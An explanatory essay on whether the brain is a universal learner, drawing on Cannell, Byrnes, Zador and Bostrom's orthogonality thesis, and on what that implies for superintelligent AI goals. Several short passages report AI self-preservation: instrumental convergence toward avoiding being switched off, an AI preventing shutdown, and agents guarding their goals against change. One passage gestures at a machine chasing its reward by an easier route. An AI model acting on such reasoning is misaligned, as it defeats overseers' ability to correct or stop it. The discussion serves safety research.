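# The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine and Whether Superintelligent AI Could Hold Goals Different from Ours

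## The question and the ideas it rests on

The universal learning machine hypothesis holds that people acquire nearly all their skills through one general learning procedure in the brain, and that evolution supplied little beyond the learning machinery, a rough architecture and a source of reward. The hypothesis grew out of neuroscience and machine learning, but it also bears on whether an AI far more intelligent than any person would have the same goals as people.

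The idea that the brain is a general learner underlies two arguments about AI goals that seem to conflict. The first is that if the brain is a general learner, what a person comes to want depends on what rewards the brain and what it encounters, so a machine that learns in the same general way could come to want something no human has ever wanted. The second is that if the machine learns from human speech, writing and behaviour, it could turn out much like a human.

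In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an article on the forum LessWrong, Cannell (2015) argued that an AI could by default end up with "a similar distribution over mindspace" to ours, because its builders will run similar learning algorithms over the same general data. In the comments, a reader suggested that it might be almost impossible in practice to give an AI a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. Cannell replied that a universal learning machine "can have any utility function". He wrote that evolution had made creatures that roughly pursue the goal of being fruitful and multiplying, so engineers could probably make one that multiplies paperclips. He also granted that some utility functions are more likely than others. His remarks are consistent, though seeing why requires some care with the terms.

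### Learners, rewards and goals

In this debate, intelligence means skill at achieving goals, which is narrower than wisdom or good judgement. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) uses a similar definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is highly skilled in only one environment. A superintelligence would outperform even the ablest humans at nearly everything that takes thought, by roughly as much as the chess program outperforms a club player.

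These definitions don't require the ends to be sensible. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and predicting what an agent will manage to do depends on its planning ability.

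A learning algorithm is the procedure that changes a system in response to experience, and a trained model is what that procedure produces. When a child learns to ride a bicycle, the algorithm is whatever in her brain uses a fall to make the next attempt slightly better. The trained model is the rider she becomes, with her balance, her habit of braking too late and her dislike of gravel. The same algorithm can produce very different models. For example, infants with much the same brain learn Portuguese if they grow up in Lisbon and Japanese if they grow up in Osaka. "Universal" in "universal learner" describes the algorithm. Goals are part of the trained model, along with knowledge and habits, which is one reason the algorithm's universality does not determine which goals the model will have.

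A learner also has a prior, which is what it assumes, or is disposed to find, before it has any experience. Newborn babies, for instance, are disposed to pick out faces. Cannell, writing from memory, says this disposition is crude and at first does not distinguish a human face from a cartoon with three blobs for eyes and mouth.

The reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learner and so determines which of its behaviours experience will reinforce. In Cannell's example of taste, a baby starts with basic taste detectors and a very simple scheme of likes and dislikes. Feedback from digestion and from general mood and health then refines the scheme over the years, until the adult enjoys bitter things like coffee and beer. Innate drives, such as aversion to pain, are the parts of the brain's reward function that the genome specifies.

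A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is an instrumental goal for almost everyone who does it. People file to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about, such as a holiday with their children.

A learner's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, can differ from its reward function. A parent who gives a child sweets for practising the piano controls the reward, but the child may come to love the music, or may only ever want the sweets. Cannell describes an untrained universal learner as a prior, an initial utility function (which he equates with the reward system) and a learning algorithm. The learner's final goals have to develop from these and its experience. Cannell therefore thinks the idea of programming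 a goal directly into such a machine does not really apply. Its designers would have to specify a rough reward function and then train the machine in just the right way.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Much of the debate about AI goals depends on a claim that Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. He holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi.

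The phrases "in principle" and "more or less" qualify the thesis. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex goals, since these take up memory. An agent may also need to connect a goal to its decision-making to count as having that goal, which takes processing power. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats all of these as weak constraints that apply in marginal cases. In a footnote, he adds the more important caveat that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects human beings.

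In the online text of *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goals, provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He restricts the claim to highly intelligent agents because one can always make an agent less intelligent, so only the upper end of the scale is in dispute. The second condition excludes goals such as wanting to be stupid.

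In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly pursue, there is a possible agent that pursues it. This excludes self-contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective, and that pursuing the goal takes no more than working out how to achieve it. For example, if aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make many of them. If the strong form is true, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could be at least as good at this.

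Yudkowsky adds that the orthogonality thesis requires only that at least one possible agent exist for each goal, not that every design accept every goal. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that by design can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about producing diamonds in the outside world. The thesis could therefore be true even if universal learners, machines that learn as brains do, could not take on every goal.

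### Possible, likely and lasting

People often confuse three questions about goals unlike ours: whether a mind could have them, whether anyone is likely to build such a mind, and whether it would keep those goals.

The orthogonality thesis claims only that a superintelligent AI could have goals different from ours, and a single example would be enough to prove it. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the thesis implies nothing about what a human researcher would want to build. How likely someone is to build such a mind depends on what developers are trying to make, what methods they have, and what goals those methods tend to produce. That likelihood is hard to calculate because there is no agreed way to count the possible goals and no agreed account of how development selects among them.

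*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that discussions of AI risk conflate claims of very different strength. The modest claim is that almost any pairing of goals and high intelligence is theoretically possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, which would make a harmful outcome nearly certain because few imaginable goals are compatible with human survival. The post partly blames the name, since many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". In a small poll its author ran on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. The author concedes that this is weak evidence. Some respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean only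 that neither strictly implies the other, and in a differently worded poll 10 of 13 people picked answers about theoretical possibility.

The slide also appears in more formal writing. Everitt and colleagues first conclude that one cannot infer from an AI's intelligence that it will see a simplistic goal as foolish and drop it, which the thesis does support. A few lines later they write that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". That may be true, but it is a prediction about the systems people will build, and a claim about what is possible cannot establish it. Bostrom also makes a prediction when he says that a machine with a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. He offers this alongside the thesis, and it needs its own support. Cannell's two remarks are consistent for the same reason, since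 "any utility function" is about what is possible, while the expectation of human-like minds is about what training on human data would tend to produce.

An agent could also start with goals like ours and lose them, or start with strange ones and outgrow them. Yudkowsky illustrates one reason to expect goals to stay stable with a story about Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he foresees that he would then commit murder, which would be terrible by his present values. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent has a reason to protect its present final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future.

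Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a new final goal, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to strike bargains. Humans also let their goals change. A person who decides to have a child may not be very fond of children but correctly predict that they will come to love this one for its own sake. Gandhi's case also depends on his knowing what the pill does and being free to refuse it. People who gradually acquire a taste for coffee, or lose interest in an old ambition, rarely face such a choice. A machine that keeps learning might be in either position, and the pill argument applies only if it can foresee the change and refuse it.

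### Why the brain matters

The human brain is the only working general intelligence whose goals we know from our own experience. We feel hunger, for example, and we know what it is to hope that a sick friend recovers. Today's AI systems also handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, but we have to infer what they want, if they want anything, from their behaviour and internal workings. Our knowledge of our own goals is incomplete, and Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what their final goals are. Even so, this knowledge lets researchers compare the goals people end up with to the processes that produced them, from the brain's reward circuits to upbringing and culture.

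How those goals arise in people affects what we should expect of machines. The rival hypothesis, evolved modularity, holds that the mind consists largely of innate programs, each specialised for a problem our ancestors faced. If that is right, an AI without those programs or an equivalent might well lack the goals that depend on them. If people instead acquire their goals mainly by general learning, a machine might acquire similar goals from similar experience, or quite different ones if its rewards or experience differ. Much would then depend on how strongly the innate drives shape what is learned.

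Human minds are a single example, which limits what they can show about minds in general. Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us only because we measure them on a human scale, and that they are close together in the space of all possible minds. All the minds we know best share an evolutionary origin. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that minds with another origin might have quite different properties, or that only a process much like evolution might be able to produce minds of this kind at all. Human conduct also depends on social norms and institutions, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that these still do not constrain AI systems. Even a machine with goals much like a person's might therefore not behave as a person would.

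Three views differ on what a superintelligence would want. The first is that a general learner can take on more or less any goal, so a superintelligence need not share ours. The second is that a learner trained on human experience becomes human-like in both its goals and its knowledge. The third is that intelligence itself limits which goals a mind can hold. If those limits ruled out unethical goals, the argument that superintelligence threatens human existence would lose a premise that, as the philosopher Müller points out, it appears to need.

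## The hypothesis that the brain is a universal learner

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell called the universal learning machine an amalgam of other researchers' proposals. He traced its roots to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has a simple and uniform architecture. Mountcastle's idea, known as cortical uniformity, dates from the 1970s and holds that the cortex is more or less a single arrangement of neurons copied many times. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, puts the number of copies in a human brain at 2 million "columns" or 200 million "minicolumns", depending on whom you ask.

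The idea is surprising because different parts of the cortex deal with sight, language, mathematics and movement. If the tissue is nearly the same everywhere, these differences probably come from the signals each part receives and what it learns from them. Jeff Hawkins popularised the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, which also drew attention to an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals into the part of a ferret's cortex that normally handles hearing.

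Nobody, including Hawkins, thinks the cortex is literally uniform. Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells, but some areas have only three, and the thickness of the layers and the shapes of the cells vary too. Byrnes compares these differences to the settings of a single algorithm. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he points out that the three-layered cortex changes gradually into the six-layered kind. He takes this as a sign that both kinds run variants of the same algorithm, because two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles, have no useful halfway versions.

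### Cannell's untrained machine

Before it has any experience, Cannell's machine consists only of its prior, its initial utility function and its learning machinery. The prior makes the machine more likely to end up running some programs than others. In an artificial neural network, the prior consists of the network's layout and a few settings that control how it learns. The learning machinery takes in observations, puts out actions, and keeps revising the program that connects the two. Ideally, it would weight each possible program in proportion to its expected utility and adjust the weights with every new observation, but any real machine can only approximate this.

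An ordinary computer can run any program, but someone has to write the program first. Cannell's universal learning machine writes its own programs and can also improve the way it learns. Before training, it consists of a small amount of code for learning and a large memory filled with random noise.

Cannell admits that a designer, or evolution, could always build innate skills into the prior. He therefore adds that the prior should be extremely small, measured in bits, compared with what the machine later learns. Both sides agree that people are born with something and learn something, so the dispute is about how much of the information in an adult mind came from the genome. Cannell claims, without giving a calculation, that the adult mind is 99.999% a product of culture.

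He proposes that only the brain's rough architecture, its machinery for learning and reward, and a small library of simple circuits are innate. The library, which he compares to a computer's operating system, gives newborns some primitive abilities to sense and move.

Cannell describes the cortex, which does most of the brain's processing, as a set of general-purpose modules that become specialized through learning. The primary visual area, one of these modules, has about 200 million neurons, but he sees no reason to think that it needs a longer genetic description than a smaller module, because the genome can encode a large area as a simple pattern that repeats.

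The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as the controller. Their main job is to choose among possible actions, and Cannell argues that the same mechanism can select which parts of the cortex exchange information. Counting the objects in a picture, for example, requires areas that process the image to exchange information with areas that can keep a running total. With 100 modules, there are 10,000 possible links between them to open or close. Cannell was unsure whether the basal ganglia control every such link or use a scheme that needs fewer resources, and he noted that testing the larger models would take much more computing power.

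The amygdala and the other reward circuits estimate how good or bad a situation is. These circuits learn too, but they can't start from nothing, so the genome has to supply a first version. Cannell illustrates this with taste, where a baby's few simple likes and dislikes grow into an adult's fondness for coffee. He thinks fear develops in a similar way, from a simple response in infancy that experience refines. He also suggests that an infant's emotions lie on a single scale from happy to sad, and that the subtler adult emotions develop from it later. If taste is typical, the genome has to specify only the starting point of each preference. The example doesn't show how many starting points there are, and Byrnes and Cannell disagree about that.

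### The case for evolved modularity

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby describe the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". These programs handle tasks such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing a mate or watching for predators, and each responds to its own cues. Steven Pinker, among the best-known advocates of this view, defended a similar one in *How the Mind Works*. Byrnes summarises the view as saying that people have separate innate algorithms for language, the behaviour of physical objects, living things and social relations.

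A good reason to expect such programs is that an animal may die before it finishes learning. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares two imaginary species that reach the same level of skill as adults. One is born with 98% of its adult skill, while the other is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and it can breed sooner. Learning is the better strategy only when it leads to a higher level of skill, or when the world changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would have to learn where the local groves are.

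Many animals have complicated skills at birth or soon after. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Zador's clearest example is deer mice, because an experiment separated the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

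Human brains also show signs of specialisation. A reader who replied to Cannell's article noted that the same regions do the same jobs in different people, and even in different species, and that damage to one region can remove a single ability, such as recognising faces, sometimes permanently. Cannell answered that the effects of damage can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because destroying the tissue that stores a skill destroys the skill, whether it was learned or innate. He added that small, short-lived animals have little time to gather experience, so a universal learner would be less useful to them and they should rely more on innate circuits. This is a reasonable answer about spiders, but it doesn't explain why the region for recognising faces is in the same place in nearly everyone. A shared rough architecture, which Cannell allows, could explain this by bringing the same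 signals to the same place.

The reader was also wary of arguing from artificial neural networks to the brain, since people tend to say that the brain works like whichever AI technique is in fashion. The warning applies to *A Decade Later* (2025), in which Cannell's company, Vast, claimed that ten years of AI progress had validated the idea that learning, rather than pre-engineered structure, is the key to building intelligent systems. That progress does show that learning can produce a very wide range of skills, but a brain could still have acquired some of them through evolution.

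### What fits in the genome

The genome is too small to list the connections in a human brain. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, by the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, gives a length of 3.055 billion base pairs without the Y chromosome. Adding the Y chromosome brings the total to about 3.1 billion. DNA has four letters, so each base pair carries 2 bits, and the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or less than one gigabyte.

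The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one bit for each would take 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. Listing the connections would take much more, because each entry has to identify the neuron at the other end. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is around 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. Zador, who made this calculation, put the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly higher than these figures give. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), which Zador co-authored, estimates five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone.

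The argument applies only to large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, with about 91,000 possible connections among them. Its genome holds some 200 million bits, so it could specify every connection, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

Cannell argues that the genome's limited space favours the universal learner, in which the genome describes the modules and learning fills them in. He adds that copying extra DNA uses energy each time a cell divides, and that evolution finds short solutions far more easily than long ones, though he grants that these pressures are hard to quantify. The size of our genome is not a hard limit, since Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large. But a genome 40 times the size of ours would still be about 15,000 times too small to list our synapses.

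Zador draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. If the genome can't list the connections, it must contain rules for making them, and a short rule can produce a lot of wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would lay out a grid of any size. He calls this compression of innate wiring into a small genome the genomic bottleneck, and he thinks most animal behaviour depends on wiring encoded this way.

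Even if compact rules can produce a grid, they may not be able to give a brain a specific skill such as recognising shapes. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether they could, using a large artificial neural network to represent the brain and a small one to represent the genome. They labelled every neuron in the large network with ten binary digits. The small network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole large network one pair at a time. The researchers briefly trained the large network to read handwritten digits, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

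At the end, a "genome" of 1,973 numbers could generate a network of 636,010 numbers, 322 times as many. With no training of its own, that network read 94% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 98% for an ordinary network after full training. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network, the score before training was still 79%. When the researchers shuffled the connections, performance fell to chance, so the skill depended on how the network was connected. If each of the 1,973 numbers takes 32 bits, the human genome would have room for nearly 100,000 genomes of this size.

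The experiment is far from biologically realistic. It achieved compression by a factor of a few hundred or a thousand, while a human brain would need a factor of several hundred thousand. The method also feeds what each network has learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do, as the researchers acknowledge. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell type connectivity* (2025) describes earlier work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that avoids the second problem. They used an evolutionary procedure that changed only the probabilities with which different types of cell connect to one another, and the resulting networks could control movement without learning to do so. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that networks generated through a bottleneck performed as well as directly trained ones on two further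 tasks, and that their connections were far more compressible.

The innate skill that Shuvaev and colleagues produced was also narrow. When they started a network with the wiring for digits and trained it to recognise clothing, it learned a little more slowly than one that started with random wiring. This resembles the compact, single-purpose programs that evolved modularity describes. The genome-budget argument therefore rules out a genome that specifies every connection in the adult brain, but Cosmides and Tooby's theory doesn't require one. The many specialised programs they propose could fit in the genome if each has a short description.

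### Byrnes's compromise

Zador asks how much of the brain as a whole is innate. Byrnes thinks this is a mistake, because some parts of the brain may learn nearly everything they do while others learn almost nothing. He asks instead whether each part "learns from scratch", meaning that at first it helps the animal no more often than chance would, and it becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. Memory is a familiar example, since a memory system is no help until it has stored some memories.

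In his January 2026 revision, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. The cortex and the striatum, which is the largest part of the basal ganglia, make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum adds about 10%. The hypothalamus and the brainstem do not learn from scratch and are useful from birth. His original figure was 96%, but he lowered it in July 2024 after deciding that he had claimed too much for two smaller structures. The figure measures only volume, so we can't infer from it how much of human behaviour depends on the rest of the brain.

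Byrnes calls the large part the learning subsystem and the small part the steering subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, the next post in his series, he compares the contents of the steering subsystem to the rules in a company's tax software, each of which meets some specific requirement. One such requirement for the steering subsystem is that a cold animal should get goosebumps. The steering subsystem also sends rewards to the learning subsystem, which is his main explanation of how similar learning algorithms can produce such different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts, while a human's might reward high social status.

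The division would also explain why the brain processes sights twice, once in the visual cortex and once in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus. A mouse that sees a dark blob expanding overhead should run, because the blob is probably a bird. The genome can't connect "bird" in the visual cortex to running away, since the cortex has yet to learn what a bird looks like and nobody can predict which neurons will end up representing one. It can, however, build a crude blob detector in the brainstem and wire that to the escape response. (How innate drives come to influence learned ideas, such as debt or popularity, is a further problem.)

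Byrnes thus applies Cannell's hypothesis to the learning subsystem and evolved modularity to the steering subsystem. His account is consistent with the burrowing mice if the circuits behind their digging, or the rewards that shape it, lie in the steering subsystem. He illustrates the second possibility with an imaginary bird whose brainstem can distinguish good songs from bad ones but contains no instructions for singing. The bird learns by trial and error until its brainstem registers its song as good. Every bird of the species might learn the same song this way, so a skill that looks innate may still come from a general learning algorithm.

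Learning from scratch is a weaker claim than cortical uniformity. Byrnes says 50,000 patches of cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms and still satisfy his definition of learning from scratch, although he doesn't believe they do. Evidence that a region starts out useless therefore isn't enough to show that one general procedure runs throughout the brain.

One of Byrnes's arguments for learning from scratch is based on the genome's limited size. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in a huge number of combinations. Byrnes finds it hard to see how a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify exactly which signals each cell mixes, and he thinks the selection is random. In fruit flies, the cells that seem to do the same job have different connections even in genetically identical individuals. If the mixing is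 random, evolution can't determine in advance which combinations will be informative, so the neurons that receive them have to learn which ones are.

This works best for the cerebellum and the fly. A commenter on the post granted both but doubted that it holds for the cortex, where connections look less random and where, the commenter added, visual neurons already respond to edges at particular angles in animals with no visual experience. Byrnes allows that learning can begin before birth, perhaps from waves of activity in the retina that serve as practice data, so it is hard to settle the dispute with evidence from newborns. He says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts about the brain he has explained on this assumption. That is a good reason for him to keep using it, but a researcher who started from evolved modularity might report the same experience.

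Byrnes and Cannell agree about most of this, but Byrnes thinks innate drives are more numerous and more complicated than Cannell does. For instance, they disagreed about why people like pictures of landscapes with water and trees. Byrnes suspects an innate response. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* he argues that an animal in the wrong habitat may freeze, starve or be eaten, so it can't safely learn where to live by trial and error, and a built-in liking for certain sights would help. He has in mind a response to some simple visual pattern that good habitats tend to contain, because he thinks an innate tree detector would be too complicated for the genome and the superior colliculus. Cannell thinks a general drive for new information already explains what people enjoy looking at, apart from sexual attraction.

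They disagree in the same way about social status. Cannell believes that children have a general drive to control what affects them, soon discover that other people's opinions affect them, and so learn to seek status. Byrnes believes that the desire for status is itself innate. Their views are closer than these examples suggest, because Byrnes once proposed that fully describing the human reward function would take "like thousands of lines of pseudocode", and Cannell said that this sounded reasonable. That is short compared with the genome, but long enough to list many separate drives.

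### What "universal" can mean

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Zador credits to a 1996 paper by David Wolpert, seems to rule out a universal learner altogether. According to the theorem, no learning algorithm can do better than all others on every possible task, and for each one there is some kind of data on which it will do badly. Zador's illustration of a closely related point is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 to come next, but a more complicated formula can produce the same four numbers and continue with 42. One that does so is

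2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4).

The last term is zero for the first four values of n and 32 for the fifth. Both answers fit the data equally well, so a learner must choose between them using its prior, which here is a preference for simple rules. That preference works well for us, but it would fail in a world where sequences usually followed the second kind of formula.

In an interview, Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, used the theorem to argue that artificial general intelligence cannot exist if the phrase means something good at anything. He acknowledged that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody cares about, and that humans show that broad intelligence is possible. He still doubted that one system would ever do all of the following tasks: predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials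 and chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

In *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Byrnes replies that "general" has two meanings. A general proof in mathematics covers every case, whereas someone who says that Boston has nice weather in general is allowing for some rain. Byrnes uses the word in the weaker sense. He also argues that a general intelligence doesn't need every skill in advance, since it can build whatever specialised tool it lacks. Given the scientific literature, a cluster of computers and thirty years, the mathematician John von Neumann might have built a good system for predicting how proteins fold, or one for directing traffic. The two tasks have little in common, but working out what sort of system would solve each, and then building it, draws on many of the same abilities. Byrnes claims only that this is plausible. That is enough to answer Richards's doubt about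 the list of tasks, which was also an intuition and not part of the proof.

A brain that acquires nearly all its skills through one procedure would not contradict the theorem, because it need not be the best possible learner at any of them. But the theorem does require the procedure to contain assumptions that suit the world it operates in. Cannell agrees that any practical learner depends on good priors, and he takes the success of artificial neural networks as evidence that the ideal amount of prior information is "just a little". Byrnes suggests that such a prior might include the assumptions that patterns tend to recur, that they are often confined to one place and time, and that things are often made of other things. These hold for almost anything a person could encounter, from faces to quantum mechanics. Evolved modularity adds many narrower assumptions, about predators, grammar or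 potential mates, and the theorem does not determine how many of those a human brain begins with.

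## The view that a general learner can be given any goal

If people acquire nearly all their skills through one learning procedure, and the brain's rewards determine which behaviour that procedure reinforces, it seems that one could keep the procedure, replace the reward function and get an equally capable mind that wants something else. In steps, the argument is:

1. The learning machinery is general, so it can acquire whatever skills its rewards and surroundings call for.
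2. The reward function is a separate part, which a designer can replace without altering the learning machinery.
3. Replacing the reward function changes what the trained model wants.
4. General intelligence therefore does not fix an agent's goals.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that a designer could give a general learner any goal. Suppose that every reward function led to one of the same fifty goals. Goals would still vary from machine to machine, but a designer could not produce most imaginable goals. To get from "goals are not fixed" to "any goal is possible", the argument needs the further premise that, for every goal, some combination of reward function and training would produce it.

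The brain offers some support for the claim that the reward function is a separate part, if Byrnes is right that a small steering subsystem supplies the rewards for a much larger learning subsystem. AI researchers sometimes build in this separation deliberately. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model to learn from a user's feedback what the user wants, and training an agent to score well with that reward model. They describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". One advantage they list is that developers could later plug in a more capable agent. That would make the system more intelligent without changing its reward. Developers could equally well keep the agent's learning algorithm and change the reward.

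Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a new reward function really changes what the trained model wants, and how predictably.

### Cannell's paperclips and Byrnes's thousand minds

Cannell wrote that a universal learning machine can have any utility function. Training a goal into a machine might be more complicated than programming it in, but he thought "the end result is just as general". As support, he compared a machine that multiplies paperclips to humans, who roughly carry out evolution's goal of multiplying.

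Cannell explained in the same discussion that people find mates and raise children because evolution put desires for such things directly into the brain's value function, not because they reasoned their way to it from first principles. Humans have multiplied as a result, although many people want no children. A paperclip machine built on the same plan might love bending wire and the sight of full boxes, and so make a great many paperclips, but it might also stop if it found an easier way to get what it loved. The comparison with evolution is good evidence that a general learner can acquire goals that serve some outside purpose fairly well, but weaker evidence that a designer could give it exactly the goal intended.

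In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes claims that training brain-like learners with 1,000 different reward functions can produce 1,000 models with "wildly different" desires, goals and intuitions about what is good and right. He adds that people can, and by default will, build AIs whose reward functions are nothing like those of any human or animal.

Byrnes believes this even though he suspects, like Cannell, that only one practical kind of learning algorithm leads to general intelligence. Some algorithms do seem to be natural solutions to a problem. For example, several people invented the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies, more or less independently. If learning is like that, future AIs may learn much as brains do. Byrnes thinks they could still end up wanting a vast range of things, because a learning algorithm is different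 from the trained model it produces.

Byrnes gives the figure of 1,000 as an illustration and cites no experiment for it. It would be hard to check by watching the machines, because he expects they might all act alike for a while. Agents with very different final goals often share instrumental goals, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that wants to count grains of sand and one that wants to calculate pi both have a reason to avoid being switched off.

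### Rewards that make any behaviour optimal

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards, offers a proof that seems to supply the missing premise about "any" goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers usually measure a policy's value by adding up the rewards it can expect to earn, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor is γ, a number between 0 and 1, the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are worth

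r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Any policy that always picks the same action in a given situation can be made optimal by the choice of reward. If every action that follows the policy gets a reward of 1 and every other action gets 0, an agent that always follows the policy receives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No other policy can receive more, because no step gives a reward above 1. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* using rewards of 0 and −1. Adding 1 to each of their rewards gives the version here, and it doesn't change the ranking of policies because it raises the value of every policy by the same amount.

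For example, imagine a machine that makes one decision a minute. It can bend a piece of wire into a paperclip or straighten a paperclip back into wire, and it never runs out of either. The discount factor is 0.9. One owner pays it 1 for bending and 0 for straightening, while another owner has an identical machine and does the opposite. Four of the possible policies then have these values:

| Policy | Value if bending pays | Value if straightening pays |
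|---|---|---|
| Always bend | 10 | 0 |
| Always straighten | 0 | 10 |
| Alternate, bending first | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Alternate, straightening first | 4.74 | 5.26 |

The machine can learn the best policy from a simple rule. It keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, starting at 0. After each action, it replaces that action's estimate with the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the higher of its two current estimates. If the reward is 1 for bending and 0 for straightening, the first bend gives an estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The second gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the third gives 2.71, and after 50 bends the estimate is about 9.95, close to its limit of 10. If the machine also keeps trying the other action, its estimate for straightening approaches 9, because straightening one paperclip brings no reward for a minute and the machine can then go back to bending, which adds 0.9 × 10. It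 therefore learns that bending is better. If straightening is rewarded instead, the same rule leads to 9 for bending and 10 for straightening, so a machine with the same learning algorithm learns to do the opposite.

Every reward function also has at least one optimal policy, a standard result that *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) relies on. Leike and colleagues list several safety problems, such as an AI preventing people from switching it off, and argue that if any behaviour would avoid these problems, then some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. The same reasoning implies that some reward function makes disastrous behaviour optimal.

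However, the proof has little to do with intelligence. A machine that only twitches follows an optimal policy for a reward function that rewards twitching. The construction also requires the designer to know the policy in advance. To give a reward of 1 for each move that a superintelligent paperclip maker would make, the designer would have to know what that machine would do in every situation, and there would be nothing left for it to learn. In practice, the designer needs a reward function short enough to write down, such as a reward for each paperclip, and has to rely on the learner to find a good policy. The proof doesn't guarantee that every goal has such a short reward function.

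Rewards also cannot express every set of preferences. Skalse and colleagues examine a world with only two states, which we can picture as a robot that can be in a kitchen or an attic. It starts in either room with equal probability and chooses at each step which room to be in next. It has four simple policies: always go to the kitchen, always go to the attic, stay put, or keep changing rooms. There are 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, and reward functions that score each step separately can produce only 12 of them.

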